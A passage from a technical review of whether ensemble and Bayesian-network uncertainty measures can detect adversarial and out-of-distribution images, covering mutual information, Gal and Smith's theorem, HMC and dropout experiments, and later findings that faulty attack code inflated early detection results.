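| 0.99 and 0.99, but the true class is B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

*JUCAL* (2026) describes the first two situations for any number of classes. In one, each member is confident in a different class, and in the other, no member favours any class. Predictive entropy is the same in both, and only the split distinguishes them.

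No measure of disagreement can detect the third case, because its value would be the same if A were the right answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests ensembles on engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members that have learned similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

An attack on the averaged prediction tends to produce the third case even if the attacker doesn't intend it. Expected entropy is never negative, so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. If an attacker pushes the averaged probability of a wrong class to 0.99 in a two-class problem, the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats, however much the members differ. Smith and Gal point out that ordinary attacks lower entropy as a side effect because they make a wrong class more probable.

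### Other measures of disagreement

Some detectors use the softmax variance, which is the variance of each class probability across members, averaged over the $C$ classes. Smith and Gal show that $C$ times this variance is the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why softmax variance works about as well in practice. But it understates disagreement among confident members, and a strong attack often leaves the members confident. With two classes, if two members give one class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, both the mutual information and the approximation are 0.020. If they give it 0.99 and 0.97, the mutual information is 0.0027 but the approximation is 0.0002.

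Pairwise KL divergence compares the members with each other instead of with their average:

$$K = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} \sum_c p_{m,c} \log\frac{p_{m,c}}{p_{m',c}}$$

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) argues for this measure because mutual information treats the averaged prediction as if it were the true model's. In the first case above, the average is 0.5, which neither member predicts. The paper also shows that the expected pairwise divergence is never smaller than the mutual information. In the same case, $K$ is 4.50 and the mutual information is 0.637. $K$ also has no upper limit, so a few extremely confident members can dominate the score. Moving the members to 0.9999 and 0.0001 raises $K$ to 9.21, but raises the mutual information only to 0.692.

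Penrod and colleagues tested two single-network methods, DUQ and SNGP. DUQ stores a central point for each class in the network's feature space and measures epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the input's features and the predicted class's central point. SNGP outputs a mean and a variance for each class score. Penrod and colleagues drew ten samples from that distribution and treated them as ensemble members so they could compute the same measures as for the other models.

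Distance in feature space can flag an unfamiliar input only if the features separate it from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training task had not required features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A distance score did barely better than chance at telling dogs from the three training classes.

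### Where the members come from

In a Bayesian neural network, the members are weight settings drawn from the distribution of weights that fit the data. Penrod and colleagues drew 50 of them by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for their toy data, but for MNIST they used a method that needs less computation and fits an approximate distribution by optimisation. Their Monte Carlo dropout model made 100 predictions per digit, each with a random 10% of the network's filters switched off. Their deep ensemble for MNIST had 30 networks with different random starting weights.

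The choice affects where the uncertainty has gaps. Smith and Gal trained a generative model with two latent variables on MNIST, decoded points from across the latent plane, and mapped a dropout network's uncertainty about the resulting images. The map had "holes" where the decoded image was nonsense but the network was confident. For example, the network confidently classified one such image as a 2. They attribute the holes to dropout exploring only weights close to a single solution. Pooling the predictions of several dropout networks trained from different starting weights closed some of the holes, though they note that such a pool is not guaranteed to match the true weight distribution.

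### Undetermined is not the same as off the manifold

Ensemble members disagree on inputs where models of the same kind, trained the same way, can fit the training data equally well but still predict different things. These inputs can be on or off the manifold.

| | The data settle the prediction | The data leave the prediction open |
|---|---|---|
| **On the manifold** | A typical digit, similar to thousands of training images. Disagreement is low. | A rare but genuine image, such as a sideways letter. Disagreement is high, and the detector raises a false alarm. |
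| **Off the manifold** | An input to which all well-fitting models extend the same rule. Disagreement is low, and the detector misses it. | An input to which well-fitting models extend different rules. Disagreement is high, as the second premise requires. |

The premise describes only the bottom right cell. For the top right cell, Schweighofer and colleagues provide some evidence from ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. When they paired an ImageNet-A photograph with an ordinary ImageNet one, mutual information was higher for the ImageNet-A photograph between 69% and 89% of the time, depending on how they obtained the members. No attacker had altered these photographs, but a defender might still want to set them aside because the classifier is often wrong about them.

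*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a simple example of the bottom left cell. Suppose only two models, $g$ and $h$, are possible, and their outputs differ at every input. A few observations are enough to rule out $h$. After that, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even at inputs nothing like the data.

Real networks can behave like this too. A Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to a Gaussian process, in which a function called the kernel says how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. With the common RBF kernel, the relation depends only on the distance between the inputs and fades over a chosen length scale $\ell$:

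$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

After one noiseless observation at $x$, the variance left at $x'$ is $1 - k^2$. This variance is 0.01 at a distance of $0.1\ell$, 0.63 at $\ell$ and almost exactly 1 at $3\ell$. Uncertainty in this model rises away from the data, but an attacker who moves an image by a tenth of the length scale would hardly raise it.

The kernel for ReLU networks depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. If the network has no bias terms, observing the output at $x$ also fixes the output at $10x$, however far away that is. D'Angelo and Henning computed exact uncertainties for several such kernels on data from two clusters and found that common architectures gave uncertainty that did not track where the data lay. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave consistent results. Being Bayesian therefore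 doesn't guarantee that uncertainty rises away from the data, which also depends on the architecture and the assumptions about the weights.

More data can also move inputs from the right column to the left. Li and colleagues added a Bayesian last layer to a fixed ImageNet network and trained it to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the distribution over weights narrowed and the model got worse at detecting out-of-distribution images, until it performed about as well as a single network.

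But some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much ordinary data is collected. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training input is at $X = 0$, where labels are coin flips, and a hidden bit determines the label at $X = 1$. Data from $X = 0$ contain no information about that bit, so the mutual information at $X = 1$ stays at 0.693 after a million observations, though one observation at $X = 1$ would remove it. Similarly, in the earlier invented example of two classes on a line, more data on the line can't determine the perpendicular weights.

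### How fast disagreement rises

Young also derives how much an ensemble disagrees in such directions. The result covers linear models with more weights than training examples, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights of typical size $\alpha$:

$$\text{variance of the members' outputs at } x = \alpha^2\,\|x_\perp\|^2$$

Here $x_\perp$ is the part of the input that lies outside the directions spanned by the training data. The starting scale $\alpha$ is a training setting unrelated to how uncertain one ought to be, yet doubling it doubles the spread of the predictions even when the training data stay the same.

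In the invented example, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a typical logit is 2, so a perpendicular move of length 1 spreads the members' logits by only about 0.1. This is far too little to make them disagree about the class. However, with 10,000 perpendicular directions, an attacker can fool one member with a move of length 0.2.

What the disagreement looks like depends on whom the attacker targets. Take an ensemble of ten members.

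- A move of 0.4 against one member takes its logit from 2 to −2 and leaves the other nine near 2. The mutual information is about 0.13.
- A move of 1.26 against the average takes all ten logits to about −2, with a spread of 0.13. Every member now gives the wrong class a probability of around 0.88, and the mutual information is about 0.001.

The second attack ends further from the manifold, in a direction the data don't constrain, yet the members agree because the average of their ten random weight vectors isn't zero and the attacker moves along it. More members make this harder, since the distance to the boundary grows with the square root of their number. The example is linear and its numbers are invented, so it doesn't predict how a trained image network behaves, but it shows that the bottom right cell of the table isn't automatically safe for the defender.

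Disagreement can also vanish without an attacker. Young trained eight small networks on a noisier version of the coin-flip problem, in which the true mutual information is 0.368. The ensemble's estimate of it fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all the networks had learned the same hedged answer of one half. However, the theorem behind this result concerns models trained across many datasets. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one dataset, and nothing in that training pushes its members towards a hedged answer on inputs away from the data.

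### Which measure suits which geometry

Penrod and colleagues compared the measures on data of different shapes. They call the entropy of the averaged prediction "epistemic entropy", but this is the predictive entropy, which Malinin and Gales label total uncertainty. Two members that both answer 0.5 agree completely but still get the highest possible "epistemic entropy". Penrod and colleagues acknowledge that this measure doesn't always identify disagreement, so they also use pairwise KL divergence.

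One of the datasets, the half moons, consists of two interlocking crescents in a plane. The crescents are two-dimensional, like the plane, so the codimension is zero and no direction leads off the manifold. Expected entropy was highest in the gap between the crescents, KL divergence was highest far from both, and predictive entropy was high in both places. Adversarial points lie near the boundary between the classes, so expected entropy was more sensitive to them, while KL divergence was better at detecting out-of-distribution points far from the crescents.

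The pattern changed on the dataset whose clusters lie along a line. There, KL divergence and predictive entropy were generally better at detecting both adversarial and foreign points, because both tend to lie off the line, where the members' boundaries diverge. Expected entropy was high mainly where the classes meet on the line.

This fits the four-case table, but the evidence is limited. It is largely uncertainty maps, and the "adversarial" points around the line were produced by random shifts. Penrod and colleagues conclude that for data on a thin manifold, such as natural images, detecting foreign or adversarial inputs by uncertainty is "generally assured". Their MNIST uncertainty results compare digits with pictures of clothing, which are much further from the digits than an attacked digit is.

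Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, also used half moons and similarly found that different scores caught different points. They placed three clusters of foreign points around the crescents. A distance score caught only the furthest cluster, and the network's highest class probability caught only points on or near the boundary. Together, the two scores caught 63% of the foreign points at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Adding two more scores, one of each type, raised this to 99.6%.

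### Blends of two images

Smith and Gal tested the measures on images that are unusual but harmless. They blended pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. One method averaged the pixels, which gives an off-manifold image of two overlaid digits. The other averaged the digits' latent codes in a generative model and decoded the result, which gives something like an ambiguous handwritten digit.

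Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent blends but peaked clearly along the pixel blends. The same difference appeared in the halfway blends of 3,000 random pairs. This supports using mutual information as a sign that an input is off the manifold, provided the decoder follows the real manifold reasonably well.

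Mutual information therefore also does not distinguish attacks from accidents. A double exposure gets a high score even though nobody altered it to fool the classifier. Predictive entropy has the same problem, and it is also high for ambiguous digits that people really write.

### Three tasks called detection

Whether a flagged double exposure counts as a mistake depends on what the detector is for. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds three mostly separate bodies of research, each with its own task:

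- telling adversarial inputs from clean ones;
- telling wrong predictions from right ones;
- telling foreign data, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier, from familiar data.

An uncertainty estimate should flag a misclassified ordinary photograph only in the second task and a correctly classified attacked image only in the first, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at another.

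Researchers usually score all three by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of targets flagged against the share of non-targets flagged at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random target has a higher uncertainty than a random non-target. Suppose three clean images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two adversarial ones have 0.3 and 0.7. The adversarial image has the higher uncertainty in five of the six clean-adversarial pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that targets tend to have lower uncertainty than non-targets.

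*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) tested the same measures on all three tasks, using ensembles of ten networks. A measure of total uncertainty worked best for finding errors in the averaged prediction. Measures of total uncertainty also had the highest average score on foreign data, where an epistemic measure came first in only one of 16 pairs of datasets. On adversarial images at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, total and aleatoric measures were best against FGSM, but epistemic measures were best against PGD. The attacked network was more certain about the PGD images than about clean ones. These attacks targeted only one member of the ensemble, which makes them easier to detect from disagreement between members.

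AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. In the small example, a threshold of 0.25 catches both adversarial images but also flags one of the three clean ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. A common summary is the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true-positive rate, but the meaning of "positive" varies between papers. Li and colleagues count familiar images as positives, so their false positives are foreign images that the detector lets through. By that definition, scores based on a classifier's outputs had an average false-positive rate of over 60% across 14 ImageNet models.

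Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 5% of clean images will flag about 51,000 images out of a million, of which only 950 will be attacks.

None of these rates accounts for attacks that fail to change the prediction. Malinin and Gales therefore propose a joint success rate, the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. If an attack fools the classifier on 20 images out of 100 and the detector misses half of those, the joint success rate is 10%. Malinin and Gales report this rate at the threshold where it equals the share of clean images rejected, so a detector can't lower it by rejecting nearly everything.

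## Whether an ideal Bayesian classifier would flag every adversarial input

A perfect detector would reduce Malinin and Gales's joint success rate to zero, because every attack would either fail to change the prediction or leave the classifier too uncertain to accept the input. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves that this holds for a Bayesian neural network, both on and off the manifold, if the network meets two conditions. The proof is short, and most of the difficulty lies in the conditions.

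### Two conditions and two cases

Suppose there are two classes, and let $p$ be the averaged probability the network gives to class 1. Gal and Smith call a prediction confident if $p$ is above $1-\tau$ or below $\tau$, for a small $\tau$ such as 0.1. An input is adversarial if it lies far from the training data and still gets a confident prediction, or if a small perturbation has turned a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. An unconfident mistake doesn't count, because a threshold would flag it.

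The first condition is that the network shares the data's invariances, such as the fact that a handwritten 7 shifted by one pixel is still a 7. The network must give the correct output, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, at every training point and every transformed copy of one. The copies are used only in the proof. The network doesn't have to be trained on them, because its architecture is supposed to ensure the correct output on them.

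The second condition is that the mutual information exceeds $H(\tau)$ everywhere outside small balls around the training points and their copies. $H(\tau)$ is the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$ it is 0.325 nats, nearly half of the two-class maximum. If every network in the average were completely certain of its answer, more than 10% would have to disagree with the rest for the mutual information to exceed this value.

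A lemma shows that the averaged output stays above $1-\tau$ in a ball around each training point of class 1. The output is exactly 1 at the training point and changes continuously with the input, so such a ball exists. Its radius $\delta$ can differ from point to point.

Every possible input then falls under one of two cases.

1. The input is inside a ball. The prediction is confident and agrees with the label at the centre, so it is correct.
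2. The input is outside all the balls. Predictive entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so $H(p) \ge I > H(\tau)$. With two classes, this puts $p$ between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, and the prediction is not confident.

Neither case allows an adversarial example. The proof also assumes that no training image has both labels, because no network could fit such an image with an output of 0 or 1.

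### How much the conditions assume

The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires the network to be uncertain wherever it isn't already known to be right. The first condition does much the same for inputs on the manifold. It covers any transformation that preserves the class probabilities, and the network can accept every valid input only if each one is a transformed copy of some training point. A network that meets this requirement already makes no errors on valid inputs. Gal and Smith say that they don't prove such a network exists, and that a network could raise its uncertainty too slowly to qualify.

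No continuous network can meet the second condition as literally stated. Continuity keeps confidence in the prediction at or above $1-\tau$ at the outer edge of the balls, so the predictive entropy there is at most $H(\tau)$. But the edge counts as outside the balls, where the mutual information must be higher than $H(\tau)$, and mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. Using two separate thresholds fixes this. If the balls use $\tau = 0.1$ and the condition outside them uses 0.05, the mutual information outside only has to exceed 0.199 nats, and the theorem then rules out wrong predictions with more than 95% confidence. Even so, disagreement between networks must make up at least 61% of the total uncertainty at the edge of a ball.

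Nothing in the lemma stops the balls from being tiny. A lookup table that recognises exact copies of its training images and rejects everything else has no adversarial examples either, but it is useless. Only the invariances prevent this. Gal and Smith illustrate the point with the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, where rotation is the relevant symmetry. A rotation-invariant network needs just one training point from each sphere, because rotating that point produces all the others. Their argument about idealised models gives four combinations:

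| | No built-in symmetry | Built-in rotation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| **Single network** | Can have adversarial examples on the spheres | None on the spheres, but possibly confident far away from them |
| **Bayesian network** | No adversarial examples, but it rejects valid points that it wasn't trained on | No adversarial examples, and it accepts every valid point |

The top right cell agrees with a general result in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). A classifier that is optimal wherever data occur has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, but it can have them if the data don't. Valid images don't fill the input space, so classifying all of them correctly isn't enough, and something like the second condition has to cover the rest of the space.

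For photographs, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the class, so Gal and Smith use test accuracy as a substitute. They show that a classifier with an expected error of exactly zero shares the data's invariances everywhere except on a set of probability zero. A real network with very few errors falls just short of this, and an attacker looks for those few errors. High test accuracy is good evidence that a network will accept most valid inputs but, as the spheres showed, weak evidence that it meets the first condition.

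### When the two conditions conflict

Building an invariance into a model makes it more certain about inputs it has never seen. This is the aim for inputs on the manifold, but the model can also become more certain about inputs off it. D'Angelo and Henning give a one-dimensional example with data that follow a repeating pattern. A Gaussian process with a periodic kernel, which assumes that the pattern repeats, had about half the test error of one with an RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029). But it was also confident far outside the range of the data, because the kernel extends the pattern there. The RBF version became uncertain outside the range, as the second condition requires. D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalisation and high uncertainty on foreign inputs can conflict.

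The spheres don't have this problem, since rotating a point never moves it off its sphere. Invariances of photographs rarely guarantee that the transformed image is still a valid input. A classifier that ignores colour when reading digits will be as confident about a bright green 7 as about the white 7s it was trained on, whether or not green digits are valid inputs.

Approximate methods can fail the second condition in a more basic way. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks disagreed less when there were few training images, both with ensembles and with Monte Carlo dropout. One would expect the opposite, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. When they trained large networks on small subsets of CIFAR-10, the mutual information was lower on pictures of house numbers than on ordinary test photographs, so a detector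 based on it would have done worse than chance. The same happened with small networks and a lot of data. Large networks with a lot of data, the usual case in practice, separated the two sets well.

### Digits with a known density

Gal and Smith needed images with a known density to see how close a real Bayesian network comes to the ideal. They trained a generative model with two latent variables on MNIST, kept the digits 0, 1 and 4, and placed a small Gaussian bump on the latent code of each digit. The sum of the bumps is a density they could compute. They drew 5,000 codes from it and decoded them into training images. Some of the images are ambiguous, so the dataset doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption about labels.

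An unrestricted attack on an ordinary network trained on these images lowered their density on average as it made them adversarial, though they still looked like the originals. This supports the premise that adversarial inputs leave the manifold, at least for this kind of attack on this dataset.

Next they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample a Bayesian network of the same design, and measured its mutual information on a grid of decoded latent codes. Mutual information tended to be high where density was low, and the correlation was strong. But every image in this test came from the decoder, so the test covers only movement along the learned surface of images, including into regions where the decoder produces nonsense. It doesn't show how fast uncertainty rises when a perturbation leaves that surface, which is the subject of the second condition.

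In a more direct test, Gal and Smith compared the momentum iterative method with random noise of the same size. The method is a many-step attack like PGD that also carries over part of each earlier step. The entropies are averages over the perturbed images, and the maximum possible for three classes is about 1.10.

| Largest change per pixel | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after the attack | Entropy after noise |
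|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At the larger size, the attack made the ordinary network misclassify almost every input with very high confidence. Against the HMC network, the attack worked only slightly better than noise, and the network's predictions became uncertain. This looks like the behaviour the theorem describes.

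The attack was weaker than it could have been, though. For each gradient, Gal and Smith drew one new network from the weight distribution and attacked that network alone, while the classifier's answer comes from the average of many. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction instead. If $q_m$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to the correct class, the gradient of that loss is

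$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_m q_m\Big) = \sum_m \frac{q_m}{\sum_j q_j}\,\nabla_x(-\log q_m).$$

Networks that still favour the correct class have a large $q_m$, so they get most of the weight. An attacker who draws one network at a time doesn't prioritise these networks, and wastes many steps on ones that the image already fools. Momentum partly compensates by combining the gradients of several steps. The 14% and 32% are therefore best read as minimum success rates for a capable attacker.

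Noise also changed 23% of the HMC network's labels at the larger size, compared with 3% for the ordinary network, and left the entropy almost as high as the attack did. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) offer a likely explanation in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it never affect the fit, so Bayesian inference leaves them exactly as random as they were before training. Each sampled network then multiplies any light in that pixel at test time by a different random number. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks these weights to zero, so the network ignores the pixel.

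That randomness makes Bayesian networks disagree off the manifold, as the second condition requires, but it can also make them less accurate on corrupted images. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, an HMC network had 44% accuracy, while a single network with the most probable weights had 69%. A detector built on this disagreement would also reject many images that are merely noisy or blurred.

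### Where dropout is wrongly confident

HMC needs too much computation for large networks, so Gal and Smith used Monte Carlo dropout to repeat the uncertainty map on real MNIST. Unlike HMC's map, dropout's had holes, which are regions far from the data where uncertainty is low. An attacker can search for these holes without gradients. Gal and Smith laid a grid over the latent plane, computed the dropout network's uncertainty at each point, and decoded the confident points furthest from the training data. The network gave 76% of these nonsense images a class probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for images made with a one-step gradient attack, though they tested only 15 images.

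Averaging several dropout networks closes some of the holes, and it also helped on larger pictures. Gal and Smith trained a standard image network to tell cats from dogs, attacked it with a limit of 0.2 per pixel, and used mutual information to separate the attacked pictures from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.63 for a single dropout network and 0.77 for five. If we count only the attacks that changed the prediction, it was 0.61 and 0.74. With five networks, an attacked picture would therefore look less uncertain than a clean one in about a quarter of pairs, far more than the zero that the theorem implies.

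### Flagging errors on the manifold

None of these experiments tests whether uncertainty can flag adversarial inputs that stay on the manifold. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) tested this on the two spheres in 500 dimensions, with only 1,000 training points. The classifier was a logistic regression on the squared coordinates, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it can learn the correct boundary. The labels contain no noise, so any justified uncertainty is epistemic.

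The attacker moved each point along its own sphere to maximize the averaged probability of the wrong class. The table shows the worst-case value of that probability next to the average probability of the correct class on clean points.

| Method | Correct class, clean points | Wrong class, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Single fit | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Bootstrap ensemble (each model fitted to a random resample of the data) | 1.000 | 0.961 |
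| Variational approximation (a bell curve fitted to the weight distribution) | 0.991 | 0.606 |
| Accurate sampling of the weight distribution | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Accurate sampling with a symmetry prior | 1.000 | 0.341 |

The single fit gave a wrong class a probability close to 1 at a point as valid as any other. With accurate sampling, the attacker could not push the wrong class above 0.558, so a rule that rejects every prediction below 0.6 would have caught every error the attack found. This rule would have rejected at most 6% of clean points, because the correct class got an average probability of 0.976 on them.

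Uncertainty can flag these points even though they are on the manifold, because the training data do not determine their class. A thousand points are too few to determine 500 coefficients, so many different ellipsoids fit them. The ellipsoid in the earlier example has coefficients of 1.2 on half of the axes and 0.4 on the rest, and it labels points with a score above 1 as outer. An inner point with all its length spread over the first half scores 1.2, so this model misclassifies it as outer. Another model, with coefficients of 1.2 on a different random half and 0.4 on the rest, gives the same point a score of about 0.8 and classifies it correctly. The two models label this point differently, but they give the same labels to typical points, whose length is spread over all the axes.

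Accurate sampling also lowered the confidence on clean inputs, from 1.000 to 0.976, because few new points are close to any training point. The symmetry prior brought it back to 1.000. This prior assumes that all 500 weights lie around one shared value, which favours nearly spherical boundaries. Confidence in the wrong class never exceeded 0.341, so even the worst point that the attacker found was classified correctly. This illustrates Gal and Smith's first condition, and it depended on knowing the answer beforehand. Bekasov and Murray say that their knowledge of the problem guided the choice of prior.

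They also tested whether the attack depended on the particular models in the average. At the worst points for accurate sampling, a fresh set of 1,000 sampled models gave the wrong class a probability of only 0.205. With unlimited samples, the worst-case probability would probably lie between 0.205 and 0.558. A fresh bootstrap ensemble still gave the wrong class a probability of 0.957, so different bootstrap models make the same mistakes.

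A more flexible variational method matched the shape of the true weight distribution better but had a worse worst case, at 0.678. The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve at the peak of the distribution, gave every point a probability of about one half, so it would have rejected clean and adversarial points alike. The model was a logistic regression with 500 weights, which is far simpler than an image network. With enough training data, even the ordinary fit withstood the attack. The experiment shows that on-manifold errors can be flagged in principle, when the weight samples are accurate and the data leave those points undecided.

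### Gradients that cancel out

Other theoretical work suggests that an ideal Bayesian network would hardly need to flag off-manifold attacks, because the attacks would fail. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) consider networks with unlimited width and training data, and their argument has three steps.

1. Each sampled network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, so its loss gradient points straight off it.
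2. For any such network, another fits the data equally well but has the opposite gradient at the point under attack. One can construct it by adding a function that is zero on the manifold and reverses the slope off it.
3. If the prior favours neither network, the two get equal weight, and their gradients cancel.

The expected gradient of the loss is then zero at almost every point of the manifold, so it gives FGSM and PGD no direction to follow. The same cancellation makes larger ensembles harder to fool in the earlier example of two classes on a line. With 10,000 perpendicular directions, averaging 25 networks is enough to make the distance to the boundary off the line equal to the distance along it.

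The third step needs more than the existence of an opposite network, because the two groups of networks must also have equal probability. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and prove a version of it for Gaussian processes, which infinitely wide Bayesian networks become. They assume that the manifold is a flat subspace. The RBF kernel shows why the result holds. The model's average output $m(x)$ is a weighted sum of kernel values between $x$ and the training points. Moving $x$ by a distance $t$ in a perpendicular direction $v$ adds $t^2$ to its squared distance from every training point, so

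$$m(x + tv) = e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}\, m(x).$$

The slope at $t = 0$ is zero. Further out, the output shrinks towards zero, where the model is undecided between the classes, but it never changes sign, so no perpendicular perturbation, however long, can change this model's predicted class.

This limit leaves out several things that matter for real classifiers. The most important is the on-manifold attack, which the original theorem excludes by assuming zero loss on the whole manifold. With finite data, only the perpendicular part of the gradient cancels. Bortolussi and colleagues measured slopes for regression networks with 512 hidden units, trained on data lying on a line in a plane. The average perpendicular slope was 0.013 for an HMC network and 0.123 for an ordinary one, but the slopes along the line were similar, at 1.20 and 1.53. A line in a plane has only one perpendicular direction. If a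 slope of 0.013 remained in each of 3,052 perpendicular directions, the combined slope would be about 0.73, more than half of the HMC network's slope along the line.

The cancellation also applies only to the average gradient, and only at points exactly on the manifold. Each sampled network still has a steep gradient of its own, so an attacker who faces only a few samples still has a gradient to exploit. PGD often starts from a randomly perturbed image, which is already off the manifold, where the expected gradient need not be zero. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step, and Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that such a step could succeed. They also have no way to measure how close a trained network is to the limit, and their result assumes samples from the true weight distribution. They suggest that using uncertainty to detect attacks might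 be useful for finite data, though it doesn't seem relevant in the limit.

Both groups use the theory to explain why bootstrap ensembles fail. They argue that resampling the data makes the models vary along the manifold but not off it, and they cite Bekasov and Murray as evidence of the failure. But the attack in that experiment stayed on the spheres, so a lack of variation off the manifold can't explain the result.

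Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory, but they found that faults in the attack code explained the image results that had at first seemed to confirm it. On MNIST, Carbone and colleagues' HMC network kept 96% accuracy under FGSM and 97% under PGD, but only 85% under random changes of the same size. This suggests a faulty attack, because a working one usually does more damage than random noise.

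## Whether uncertainty separates adversarial from clean images in trained networks

Weak attacks make detectors look good for the same reason they make classifiers look robust. In 2017 and 2018, the first experiments on using uncertainty to detect adversarial images gave encouraging results. Later tests with stronger attacks and corrected code mostly reversed those results, though HMC on MNIST was a partial exception.

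### The early results

Feinman and colleagues tested their detector, which combines dropout uncertainty with the density of training examples in feature space, against five attacks. The first was FGSM, and the next two were versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does. One stopped as soon as the label changed, while the other continued well past that point. The last two, JSMA and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, make large changes to only a few pixels. The table gives the percentage of images whose uncertainty rose, or whose density fell, under each attack.

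| Attack | MNIST, uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10, density fell | CIFAR-10, AUROC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| BIM, stopped at the label change | 99.2% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| BIM, continued | 60.7% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

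With all the attacks pooled, the detector's AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on street-view house numbers. It detected the continued version of BIM better than any other attack, even though that attack raised uncertainty on only 4% of the CIFAR-10 images. The detector was a logistic regression trained on examples of these attacks, so it could rely on density when adversarial images had lower uncertainty than clean ones. A detector that used only high uncertainty would probably have done much worse than chance against continued BIM on CIFAR-10.

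Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four kinds of approximate Bayesian network on MNIST. They computed FGSM perturbations from either the averaged prediction of 100 sampled networks or a separate ordinary network. In both cases, mutual information and predictive entropy rose with the perturbation size ε, and they concluded that such networks could form the basis of a detector. Their white-box attack correctly targeted the averaged prediction, which is the classifier's output, but it took only one step.

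Rawat and colleagues ran some of their comparisons at ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn almost any digit into a grey square. At that perturbation size, the uncertainty on attacked digits was similar to that on digits with heavy random noise. Rawat and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as far from the data, but it is weak evidence about faint perturbations. One of the four networks was also very confident about some images of pure noise.

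Smith and Gal then tested larger photographs. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network with dropout to tell cats from dogs, and averaged 20 predictions per picture. The detector had to separate adversarial pictures from a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with random noise. The results below are for a perturbation limit of 5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and a limit of 10 gave similar results.

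| Attack | Labels changed | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| BIM | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Mutual information did better than chance, which Smith and Gal took as support for using it. Predictive entropy did far worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.05, because the network was usually more certain about attacked pictures than about clean ones. Flagging unusually low entropy instead would have scored 0.95, but an attacker could evade that rule by stopping once the network was about as confident as it is on a clean picture.

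### Errors in the code

Feng and colleagues went through the published code behind these and other claims. In the cats-and-dogs experiment they found three errors.

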